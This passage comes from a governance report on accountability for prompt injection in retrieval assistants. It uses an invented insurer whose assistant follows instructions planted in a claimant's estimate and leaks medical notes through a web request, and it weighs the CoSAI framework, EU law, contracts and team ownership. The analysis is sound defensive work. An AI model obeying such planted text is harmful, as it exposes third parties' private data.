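| AI system user | Business and usage | Follow the rules; report anything odd | Claims handlers |
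| Data provider | Information | Check quality; track origin; classify data | Data owners |
| Application developer | Application | Check inputs and outputs; control users' access | Application team |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Application and platform | Supply software that runs agents and their tools safely | Outside supplier |
| AI platform provider | Platform | Secure the infrastructure; supply sign-in and access tools | Cloud supplier and platform team |
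| AI model serving | Platform | Run the model securely; check its inputs and outputs | Company that hosts the model |
| Model provider | Model provider | Train and test the model; publish its known weaknesses | The model's developer |

The governance role fills one of the gaps at Brackwater, where no job description included accepting the residual risk. The data provider role fits less well, because CoSAI's definition covers anyone who supplies data for a model to work on, including the claimant who sent Brackwater the poisoned estimate. An attacker can't be relied on to check the quality of that data, so the head of claims has to take the role for everything that arrives in her mailbox.

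### The chatbot example

CoSAI shows how the layers work with an invented incident. A prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a chatbot that serves a company's customers, and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties answer for different parts of it:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model can be hijacked, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for keeping customers' systems isolated, which limits how far the damage spreads.
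- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The company that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

The investigators can then ask which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one, instead of arguing over whose fault the whole incident was. This approach suits the kitchen-floor attack fairly well. The cloud platform's isolation worked, but the model followed planted instructions, the application team let it access the web while it was reading text written by strangers, and nobody had decided which documents the assistant could reach on a handler's behalf.

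The model provider's duty is the vaguest of the four. CoSAI doesn't set an acceptable rate of successful attacks, so a provider that published a poor result could say it had met its obligation. None of the four duties covers how the planted text got in; for that, CoSAI refers readers to a table of the different kinds of text in a prompt.

### Who answers for retrieved text

CoSAI's table lists the party accountable for the state of each kind of text. The version below merges three agent rows with identical entries.

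| Kind of text | Raw infrastructure | Managed platform | Packaged software |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Agents' planning, tool calls and sequences of steps | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| The model's built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

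Brackwater's assistant runs on a managed platform, so the table lists the accountable party for the poisoned estimate as "Shared". This is the only such entry, and it contradicts the rule of one accountable party. It is also the entry that matters most for indirect prompt injection. The framework exists to prevent the kind of argument that could follow, in which Brackwater could say that the platform provider should have screened the text and the provider could say that Brackwater chose the mailbox.

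CoSAI has a reason not to give a single answer. Some managed platforms only run the model, while others also store the documents and perform the search, so one answer would be wrong for some customers. Elsewhere, CoSAI defines "shared" to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations, but the table doesn't define them. To follow CoSAI's own rule, Brackwater would have to split "retrieved documents" into smaller components, such as choosing sources, storing permissions and filtering the search, and give each a single owner.

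The same conflict appears in other parts of the framework. A summary of the evidence for each layer lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Another table, on raw infrastructure, marks every layer as "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full customer accountability. The next row marks the same layers as "provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating them. CoSAI may have meant the second row to describe only the provider's portion, but the table doesn't show where that portion ends.

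CoSAI also ties accountability to how independently an agent acts, on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action and remains accountable for it. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves or supervises the agent's work, accountability moves to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider and the application developer share it. At Brackwater, a person checks each of the assistant's letters before it goes out, which is level 2, but nobody watches the assistant open web pages, which is closer to level 4. Accountability for the web request that leaked the medical notes is therefore again shared.

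For packaged software, the table makes only the developer accountable for the state of retrieved documents, but this may be wrong. CoSAI's description of packaged software leaves data classification with the customer. Suppose Brackwater buys a finished assistant, and it reveals the directors' salary review because the file is in a folder open to all staff. Under the table, the developer would be accountable for oversharing that only Brackwater can correct.

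The table would make more sense if it made the developer responsible for how the software selects and handles text, and the customer responsible for the text itself and who may read it. The developer would then be accountable if the software failed to apply a permission or passed on hidden text, and Brackwater would be accountable if a permission was too broad. Microsoft divides responsibility for Copilot roughly this way.

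CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties. It leaves those to law, contracts and company policy, and advises companies to agree on remedies with each supplier. This is reasonable for a voluntary document, but it means naming a model provider as accountable gives Brackwater no claim against it.

### The case for naming one party

The case for having such a framework holds despite these flaws. CoSAI (2026) writes in its announcement that when an AI system causes harm, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the limitations of the model. Each explanation can be reasonable, as the positions of Brackwater's teams were, so the dispute can go on for a long time while the leak stays open.

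One application may use several models, a cloud platform and another supplier's agent software, and the team that maintains it may have had no part in choosing any of them. Separate contracts cover each supplier but not the points where their products meet. Companies also have to answer to outsiders. For example, a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool must be able to show an auditor who validated it and what happened when the underlying model changed. These details are much easier to work out before an incident.

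CoSAI uses two cases to illustrate the harm of delay. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement fare that its chatbot had described wrongly, and customers of a car dealership got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. CoSAI says both happened because nobody had decided what the chatbot could promise. That is plausible, but CoSAI gives no evidence of how either company had divided the work, and neither case involved planted text in a retrieved document. CoSAI also claims that clear accountability eliminates finger-pointing, but it reports no results from any company that has adopted the framework.

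The strongest part of CoSAI's case is that it requires proof. Every assignment needs evidence that someone can check, and suppliers have to provide a minimum set:

| Supplier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card describing the model and its limits; documentation of training data; bias tests; results of authorised attacks; list of software components |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how controls worked over a period; summary of penetration tests; committed response times for incidents |
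| Agentic provider | Documentation of how agents behave and how people can override them; SOC 2 Type II report |
| Packaged software supplier | Everything above that applies to its product |

Companies need more evidence for agents that are more independent. For levels 2 and 3, they have to test the means of overriding an agent every quarter and log its attempts to cross its limits. For levels 4 and 5, they also have to test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment.

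This would have helped Brackwater, because a buyer with a list can ask every candidate for the same documents and take any refusal into account. Customers also have few other ways to check. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation. Customers who buy through a reseller can't even confirm which model is answering without extra safeguards.

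The evidence is hard to get. VentureBeat found gaps in what Google and Meta publish about their models' safety, although employees of both companies reviewed CoSAI's framework. Even good documents would describe the suppliers' products, not Brackwater's mailbox. CoSAI's summary of evidence for the information layer lists privacy assessments, dataset descriptions, and records of data sources and consent. It doesn't list a test of whether the permissions in an index still match those at the source. Nadia kept her access to the injury files because they didn't match.

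### Putting the framework into practice

CoSAI sets out a rollout in three phases. In the first 30 days, the company lists its AI systems and suppliers, looks for gaps in responsibility, reviews past incidents and contracts, and adapts the framework to its industry. Over the next 90 days, it sets up a governance committee and adds responsibility tables to supplier contracts, then puts controls, monitoring and incident plans in place, and finally tests them in exercises where staff talk through a hypothetical attack. In the third phase, which lasts 12 months, it holds regular reviews with suppliers and staff.

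The contracts are the least realistic part of this schedule, because a mid-sized insurer is unlikely to get a large cloud company to change its standard terms within a month. The insurer could more easily record where those terms leave gaps and decide which of its own teams will cover them.

CoSAI's template for a committee has an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer. The information layer's lead comes from operations or security, and the model provider layer's lead comes from supplier management. At Brackwater, the head of claims would have no seat, although she decides who may read the claims files. The model team would have no seat either, so its test results would reach the committee only if the supplier manager brought them. Brackwater could adapt the template to add both.

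The first phase counts as successful once the company has mapped every AI system to the layers, categorised every supplier and documented every gap. A company could do all three and still be as easy to attack as before. The exercises in the third month are a better test. If Brackwater's staff talked through the kitchen-floor attack, they would reach the "Shared" entry within minutes and have to decide who is responsible. CoSAI also suggests giving the framework to a language model and telling it to assign exactly one accountable party to each component. A model asked about retrieved documents on a managed platform would have to either break its instructions or contradict the table.

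### The models compared

The table below shows who answers for retrieved content, for permissions and for weaknesses in the model under each scheme.

| Scheme | Retrieved content | Permissions | Weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, managed platform | Customer | Customer | Divided: Microsoft secures the platform and shares responsibility for the model's design and tuning |
| Microsoft, packaged software | Microsoft for the safety systems; customer for managing its data | Customer sets them; Copilot applies them | Microsoft |
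| AWS, Bedrock | Customer | Customer | Nobody named; the customer has to prevent injection |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Every provider role, with the customer checking | Every party, for agents | Every provider role for separating instructions from data, with the customer checking |
| CoSAI, managed platform | Shared | Customer; application developer for access controls in the software | Model provider |
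| CoSAI, packaged software | Application developer | Customer; application developer for access controls in the software | Model provider |

Wherever the table has "customer", Brackwater still has to choose between the head of claims, the platform team, the application team and the model team. CoSAI divides work within a company more than the other models do, since one company can hold its data provider, application developer and governance roles. But its detailed responsibility tables have only one column for the customer's organisation and its users, so Brackwater could fill in every row without deciding whether the head of claims or the platform team is responsible for the poisoned estimate.

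## What do law and contracts settle whatever the company decides?

Brackwater can divide the work among its teams however it likes, but the division binds only its own staff. If a claimant's medical notes reach a stranger, the claimant has a complaint against Brackwater Mutual, whichever department was marked accountable in its responsibility matrix. Regulators also investigate the company, and a supplier owes Brackwater only what the law and its contract require. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who points out that he isn't a lawyer, says in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* that the company is responsible because it collected the data and has agreements to protect it.

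Suppose Brackwater has a branch in Germany that uses the assistant, so that EU law applies to its work there.

### Personal data in the index

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. Brackwater is the controller for claims files. A supplier that handles the data on Brackwater's instructions is a "processor" and has its own security duties. People harmed by a breach of the rules can claim full compensation from any liable company, which can then recover the other liable companies' shares from them.

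The attacker's crime doesn't excuse the company. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, although a successful hack doesn't in itself prove that it was inadequate. Brackwater would have to defend an index that kept no record of who could see which documents.

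The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, published advice on this kind of system in 2025, the *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. The authorities want access limits on the index and the source documents because, within the language model itself, nobody can control which user sees what. With those limits in place, a company may use even health data if it meets the other legal requirements. The advice isn't law, but a regulator can use it to judge Brackwater's index.

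Data protection law also limits what a company may use data for. Suppose a handler works on claims for three days a week and on fraud investigations for two. A filter that checks only her name returns the same files every day. The Datenschutzkonferenz wants staff to have the right role for the purpose before they search, so she would need to search as a claims handler or as an investigator, depending on the day's work. It also asks companies to check whether computing embeddings still serves the purpose they collected a document for. A claimant who sends Brackwater a repair estimate for a floor expects it to pay for the repair, and may not expect the estimate to help answer questions about other people's claims.

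People's rights to see, correct and delete their data extend to the index, the prompts and the answers. The Datenschutzkonferenz considers deletion from an index straightforward, because software can address each entry directly. But Liu and colleagues describe deleted embeddings that survived until engineers rebuilt the index, which suggests that the platform team should check that deleted data is gone.

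Brackwater would find the advice on sources hardest to follow. The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, and finds that web search regularly fails its tests for external data. Taken literally, this advice would require Brackwater to disconnect its claims mailbox, since most claimants are strangers. The Datenschutzkonferenz bases the advice on transparency and accuracy, so a company could argue that a letter retrieved only for the sender's own claim raises neither concern.

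The guidance names data poisoning as a threat and cites PoisonedRAG, but it doesn't discuss instructions hidden in retrieved text. It also assumes that one organisation runs the whole system on its own machines. Brackwater rents its model, so it would have to work out separately what the supplier may do with the passages in each prompt.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has one developed under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. The provider supplies the whole system, so the company that trained the model isn't necessarily the provider of Brackwater's assistant. The Act's scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, covers providers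 wherever they are based if they put a system into service in the EU.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. This duty is broad enough to include indirect prompt injection, although the article doesn't name it. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A retrieval index isn't training data, so the general duty covers a poisoned index more clearly than the training data example does. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it suits the system's purpose.

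The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

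These duties probably wouldn't apply to Brackwater's assistant even after 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims. If Brackwater later used the same index to price health policies, Article 15 would apply, and the claims mailbox would be part of a high-risk system.

A lighter duty applies at every risk level. Under the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. Brackwater could start by teaching its clerks that an estimate can contain text they can't see. If it put a chatbot in front of claimants, it would also have to tell them that they were dealing with AI. The postponements don't cover that duty, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice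 from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

### Liability for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Brackwater would be the manufacturer of its assistant. The model's supplier would probably be the manufacturer of a component.

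The rules take effect through national law and apply to products that enter the market or first go into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Systems already in use stay under the old rules unless someone modifies them substantially. By default, that means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that adds to the danger. An application team that gives an existing assistant web access in 2027 could bring that assistant under the new rules.

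The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| What happens to the claimant | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical notes leak, with no further harm | No, but data protection law may |
| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly |
| A hijacked assistant drafts a letter that wrongly calls the wiring safe, and the claimant gets an electric shock | Yes, if the assistant was defective and caused the injury |
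| Planted text leads to a payout that is £3,000 too low | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The kitchen-floor attack is in the first row, so the new directive would add little to the claimants' rights. In the electric shock case, Brackwater could argue that the letter caused the harm and that information isn't a product. The claimant would reply that the defect was in the software that wrote the letter. The directive supports both premises, so a court would have to decide which describes the accident better. Cause is also harder to establish because a handler checked and sent the letter.

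### When a vulnerable model is a defective one

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can make it defective. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a model provider isn't protected merely by publishing its injection results. However, a court can't call a model defective solely because a better one exists, so the wide gaps between models in injection tests wouldn't be enough to prove a defect.

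The directive also lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is weak for prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, because it doesn't cover known defects, even those that nobody can fix. It is harder to say how much resistance the public can expect from a kind of product that no supplier has made fully resistant.

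The model provider has a better defence. A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. The provider could point out that Brackwater connected a mailbox open to strangers, gave the assistant web access and let one account read everything. This argument would be less convincing if the provider's update caused the weakness. Manufacturers stay responsible for defects that their software updates introduce, and for failing to provide security updates that were within their control.

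If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can reduce what it owes that person by blaming the attacker. If Brackwater's text extractor is open-source software that volunteers supply outside any business, the volunteers aren't liable for a defect in it, but Brackwater is if it built the extractor into its product.

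The directive also gives Brackwater a reason to keep good records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If Brackwater fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it was likely. Without logs of what its assistant retrieved, Brackwater would have trouble rebutting either presumption.

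### Air Canada's chatbot

Older law can also hold a company to what its system tells people. In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada over a chatbot that had wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, according to CoSAI.

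The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve injection, but it suggests how a court might approach an injection case. Suppose planted text leads Brackwater's assistant to draft a letter promising £8,000, a handler sends it, and the claimant hires a builder because of the promise. Brackwater couldn't blame its software, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a court would then look at its controls. If the claimant had planted the text himself, he could hardly say he had relied on the promise in good faith.

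### What a supplier's contract can change

A contract can move losses between Brackwater and its suppliers. It can't reduce what either of them owes an injured person under the directive. Four kinds of clause matter most after an injection:

| Clause | What it commonly does | What Brackwater needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Makes the customer answer for the data it submits | Does this include a stranger's document that the search put into the prompt? |
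| Security | Commits the supplier to protecting its own systems | Is a hijacked model a security failure if nobody broke into those systems? |
| Indemnity | Makes one company cover outsiders' claims against the other | Which company pays, and for which claims? |
| Liability cap | Limits what the supplier pays in total, often to about a year's fees | Is there a higher limit for leaks of personal data? |

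An AI vendor's indemnity may not cover data leaks. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Those promises would not help Brackwater if a claimant sued over leaked medical notes. Sanders warns that AI vendors may also ask customers to indemnify them, and advises customers to negotiate. He also suggests asking lawyers about insurance against data leaks, which would shift part of the loss to an insurer.

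If a contract doesn't mention injected content, Brackwater would have to show that the supplier broke some more general promise. That would be difficult with a supplier such as Amazon, whose documentation makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. Whether that documentation is binding depends on whether the contract refers to it. Even a successful claim may recover little. If Brackwater pays £60,000 a year for its model, a leak costs £1 million and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the supplier would pay at most 6% of the loss.

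The directive lets a business that builds a small company's software into its own product waive its right to recover compensation from that company if the software proves defective. If Brackwater bought its agent software from a start-up, it should check whether it signed such a waiver, because Brackwater may then be the only company left to pay.

### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

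Economists have a general answer to who should bear a loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) compares legal rules by adding the cost of precautions to the expected cost of the accidents that still happen. The best rule makes the total as small as possible. With two parties, the total is

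*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) × *H*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what each party spends on precautions, *p* is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *H* is the harm.

Suppose a leak at Brackwater would cost £1 million and has a 20% chance of happening in a year if nobody acts. Brackwater can cut the chance to 4% by spending £50,000 on permission filters and a list of approved web addresses. The model provider can halve whatever chance remains with extra training that costs £5,000 per customer. These figures are invented.

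| Who takes precautions | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Model provider only | 10% | £100,000 | £5,000 | £105,000 |
| Brackwater only | 4% | £40,000 | £50,000 | £90,000 |
| Both | 2% | £20,000 | £55,000 | £75,000 |

If the law had to choose one party, it should choose Brackwater, because £90,000 is less than £105,000. But a provider that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to spend the £5,000, so the total stays £15,000 higher than it could be. The same waste occurs with every customer in Brackwater's position.

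Splitting the loss in half is worse in this example. The provider would train the model, since £5,000 would save it £50,000. Brackwater's controls would then cut the expected loss by another £80,000, but Brackwater would save only half of that, £40,000, so it wouldn't pay £50,000 for them. The total would be £105,000.

A rule based on fault works better because it gives both parties a reason to take precautions. Suppose a party that skips its precaution pays the whole loss, and Brackwater pays if neither skips one. The provider would rather spend £5,000 than face an expected bill of £40,000. Brackwater would rather spend £50,000 and bear the remaining £20,000 than face £100,000. The rule depends on a court knowing which precautions each party should have taken, but nobody has set an acceptable rate of successful injections for models.

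The two companies could also reach the best result by contract. If Brackwater bore the whole loss, it would gain £20,000 from the provider's extra training, so it could pay for the training and still come out ahead. This arrangement resembles the optional defence that Chen and colleagues propose. But Brackwater would struggle to get such a clause, and it couldn't easily check whether the provider had done the extra training.

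Brackwater could instead ask the provider to bear the loss, but a low liability cap would give the provider no financial reason to pay for the £5,000 training. With Brackwater's controls in place, the training lowers the chance of a leak by two percentage points. Under a £60,000 cap, that cuts the provider's expected loss by £1,200. The cap would have to exceed £250,000 for the provider to gain from the training.

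The theory predicts that a party with nothing to lose will take too little care. A provider with a reputation to protect has a reason to be careful beyond liability, as long as customers can see its test results.

### When the cheapest precaution changes

The cheapest way to prevent harm varies from case to case. In the kitchen-floor attack, it was probably a list of approved web addresses, which Brackwater controls. When a spreadsheet's hidden formatting changes a number, it may be to correct the extractor, which helps everyone who uses that software. If attackers find a new phrasing that hijacks a model for every customer, the model provider can respond more cheaply than thousands of companies can. The cheapest way also changes with each release. For example, xAI's customers had more to do before Grok 4.7 replaced the much weaker Grok 4.5.

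A law that named one party in advance would therefore sometimes name the wrong one. Letting courts find the cheapest precaution after each accident would be more accurate, but companies couldn't know beforehand how much to spend, and lawsuits are expensive.

EU law partly avoids the problem, because under the directive an injured person only has to find a liable manufacturer, not work out who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The GDPR works similarly for leaks. Every company that might have to pay the full sum has some reason to be careful. The problem returns when the companies divide the bill, because caps and waivers then take effect, and the company with the stronger bargaining position wrote them.

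The law also treats Brackwater as a single party. If a court orders it to pay £1 million, the company pays, and the judgment doesn't reduce the budget of the engineer who scheduled the nightly copy or the manager who approved web access. No statute changes the incentive of a department that pays for a control but not for the leak, which is the same as the model provider's incentive in the example.

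## Which part of the company should own the problem?

Outsiders can hold Brackwater responsible as a single company, but its directors have to decide who inside it is responsible for a hijacked assistant. Whoever they choose needs the authority to change or stop the assistant and the money to pay for controls. The main candidates are a central security team, the business owner of each product, a platform team whose gateway handles every search, a committee or chief AI officer, and the "three lines" model that banks and insurers use to manage risk.

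### Who owns AI security now

Four surveys give some idea of who holds the job today. Acuvity, which sold AI security software, ran one in 2025, and Proofpoint, a larger security vendor, has republished the full results under its own name as *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled people in those jobs. HiddenLayer (2026), another security vendor, surveyed IT and security leaders. The advisory firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed chief information security officers (CISOs), and IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives some of the results.

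| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Over 275 US security and technology leaders, August–September 2025 | Security products | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" | Chief information officer 29%; security chief 14.5% |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology staff worldwide, 2026 | Training and credentials, including in AI security | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20%; chief information or technology officer 18%; security chief 13% |
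| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders, published March 2026 | AI security software | Wording not in the announcement | 73% report internal conflict over who owns AI security controls |
| IANS | 113 security chiefs, April–May 2026 | Advice and recruitment for security chiefs | Whether ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | Yes, for 74% of those optimistic about AI risk and 40% of pessimists |

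Acuvity's result attracted attention because security chiefs came fourth. Chief information officers, who run a company's IT, were clearly ahead. The order below them means little, because chief data officers had 17.4%, infrastructure teams had 15%, and about one respondent separated infrastructure teams from security chiefs. The published answers don't include a business owner, a committee or a chief AI officer, so the survey can't show how common those arrangements are.

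The Acuvity report contains other careless errors. It labels a question about likely incidents "select one only", but the answers add up to 301%. It claims that 39% of companies lack any form of AI governance, but its chart shows only 3%. The other 36% described their governance as "defined" or "ad hoc".

ISACA asked who would answer for harm, not who does the security work, so a company could truthfully name its board to ISACA and its chief information officer to Acuvity. The 20% who didn't know may include people whose companies have chosen someone but told few employees. That is still a problem if the employees who weren't told would have to report an attack.

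HiddenLayer's 73% is the hardest figure to use because "conflict" could mean an argument about whose budget pays for a filter, or a deadlock that leaves a company without one. HiddenLayer also has an interest in the answer, since it sells software to companies worried about this problem. *AI Governance Programs* (Bansal, 2026) reports that 54% of organisations can't say who owns AI governance, but gives no source for the figure. Bansal is an executive at Schellman, which audits companies' compliance.

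Satyam Sinha, Acuvity's former chief executive, who now leads AI security at Proofpoint, says in The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* that chief information officers are ahead because companies first have to make an IT decision about which AI tools to adopt and on what terms. He says security usually comes later, and he expects the job to pass to security chiefs as companies mature.

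### What the surveys asked about injection and retrieval

None of these ownership questions mentions prompt injection or retrieval, which come up only in the surveys' questions about threats and controls. In Acuvity's question about likely incidents, prompt injection was one of nine options and ranked outside the top three. Acuvity also asked which part of the AI supply chain was riskiest, and "data sources and embeddings" came first with 31%.

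In an IANS survey of security chiefs, 74% said their AI systems pulled data from external sources, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection and 15% filtered the model's output. At least 55% were therefore taking in outside data without injection defences. About 71% had never tested their AI systems with attacks, and 37% said such testing wasn't currently a priority.

*The Attack Surface*, a survey by another security vendor, Darktrace, found that 60% of respondents had role-based controls on access to AI tools and 34% had prompt filtering or other controls on inputs and outputs. The 60% figure does not measure permission-aware retrieval, because controls on access to a tool determine whether a claims handler may open the assistant, not which passages the assistant may fetch for her.

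In a Cloud Security Alliance (2025) survey of 300 IT and security staff, which Google paid for and helped to write, 52% named data exposure as their top security concern and 10% named data poisoning. Poisoned data caused the exposure at Brackwater, so a company that gives the two concerns to separate teams may miss the link between them.

### A central security team

Security staff already investigate attacks on every system in the company, and they have no launch date to meet. If an attacker hijacks the personnel department's assistant, the same team can protect the claims assistant the next day. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that AI governance belongs to the security chief, who combines technical knowledge, experience of managing risk and a view across departments. IANS has an interest in this conclusion because it advises security chiefs, but the argument is reasonable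 for attacks, which most other managers have never dealt with.

If security staff owned the problem, they would control only part of what they answered for. At Brackwater they could test the assistant, watch its logs and insist on a list of approved web addresses. They couldn't decide who should read injury files, rebuild the index or say whether an amended payout rule was genuine. IANS acknowledges that questions such as bias and regulation go beyond a security chief's usual job.

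A security chief with responsibility but little control tends to block AI tools. In IANS's polling, 56% of organisations blocked most AI tools and listed the exceptions, and another quarter allowed most tools and blocked a few. Blocking works well on a public chatbot that staff open in a browser, but it doesn't fix an index that the company built without access permissions.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* that 81% of the security chiefs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to have a fully staffed team (41% against 9%). This fits the idea that an owner needs authority and money, but the findings are about confidence rather than safety, and optimistic security chiefs may also describe their budgets and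 staffing more favourably.

This arrangement depends on a security chief, and some companies don't have one. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 49% reported having a security chief in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

### The business owner of each product

The business owner is the manager who wanted the product and whose department uses it. At Brackwater, this was the executive who approved the assistant. Only someone in that position can weigh a feature's value against its risks. If opening web pages saves each handler five minutes a day, the business owner can decide that the time saved isn't worth the risk and have the application team remove the feature, while a security adviser could only recommend removing it.

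Deloitte proposes a version of this arrangement and, like CoSAI, wants one accountable owner. Each significant use of AI gets a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees its risk, along with a written record of who may approve, pause or restrict the system. The security chief helps define the controls but doesn't own the outcome by default.

The business owner has authority and a budget but doesn't always have a reason to use them, because the leaked files may belong to another department, as the medical notes did in the kitchen-floor attack. The directors could give the owner a reason by charging the cost of a leak to the department whose product caused it. They could also let the head of injury claims veto any product that reads her files.

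Product teams may also lack the skills or the encouragement to do security work. Before retrieval assistants were common, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. But they also thought about the whole workflow around a model, which many academic papers ignored. That habit would help with retrieval, where the weak point is often a mailbox or an index.

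*"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to addressing whose job security is. Based on interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers, it traces missing defences to three causes: employers gave staff little motivation or training, staff couldn't judge how large the risk was, and company goals favoured other work. The study concerns attacks on older kinds of model, so it doesn't show what people who build assistants think in 2026. But the third cause has more to do with management than technology, and a business owner with a launch date could easily recreate it.

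Security advice has little force if the security team can't block a launch. If Brackwater's security staff had warned the application team about web access a week before the launch, the team could have noted the warning and launched anyway. The arrangement works better if the business owner has to sign for each piece of advice that the team rejects, because a named person has then accepted the residual risk.

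### A platform team with a gateway

A gateway is a service that stands between the company's applications and its content. It runs the permission-aware search for every application and records what each search returned. If applications can reach the index only through the gateway, their programmers can't skip the permission filter. The server-managed searches that Arceo and Narsing tested had the same advantage.

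Suppose Brackwater has ten applications, each with its own filter, and each filter independently has a 5% chance of a serious bug. The chance that at least one application leaks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single gateway would have only a 5% chance of a bug, but that bug would expose all ten applications, so the average number of leaking applications is 0.5 either way. The gateway lowers that average only if the platform team builds it better, which should be possible because the company pays for one careful job instead of ten hurried ones. Repairing the gateway also fixes the problem for every application at once.

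People will find ways around a gateway that slows them down. A team in a hurry may connect its application directly to a document store, or a department may buy software with its own search. IANS reports that nearly 80% of organisations use several AI suppliers, each with different security controls, so a single gateway can't cover everything by default. The platform team can make the document stores refuse any connection that doesn't come from the gateway. For bought software, someone has to check the supplier's own filter before the company signs the contract.

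A platform team would fully control the permission filter but have very little control over the rest, such as the assistant's prompts or an injected instruction that uses only the access the handler already has. Making the team accountable for every hijacked assistant would therefore repeat the security chief's problem of answering for things one barely controls. The team's budget usually comes from central IT, which gets little credit for leaks that don't happen, so the gateway needs money that product departments can't cut.

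### A committee or a chief AI officer

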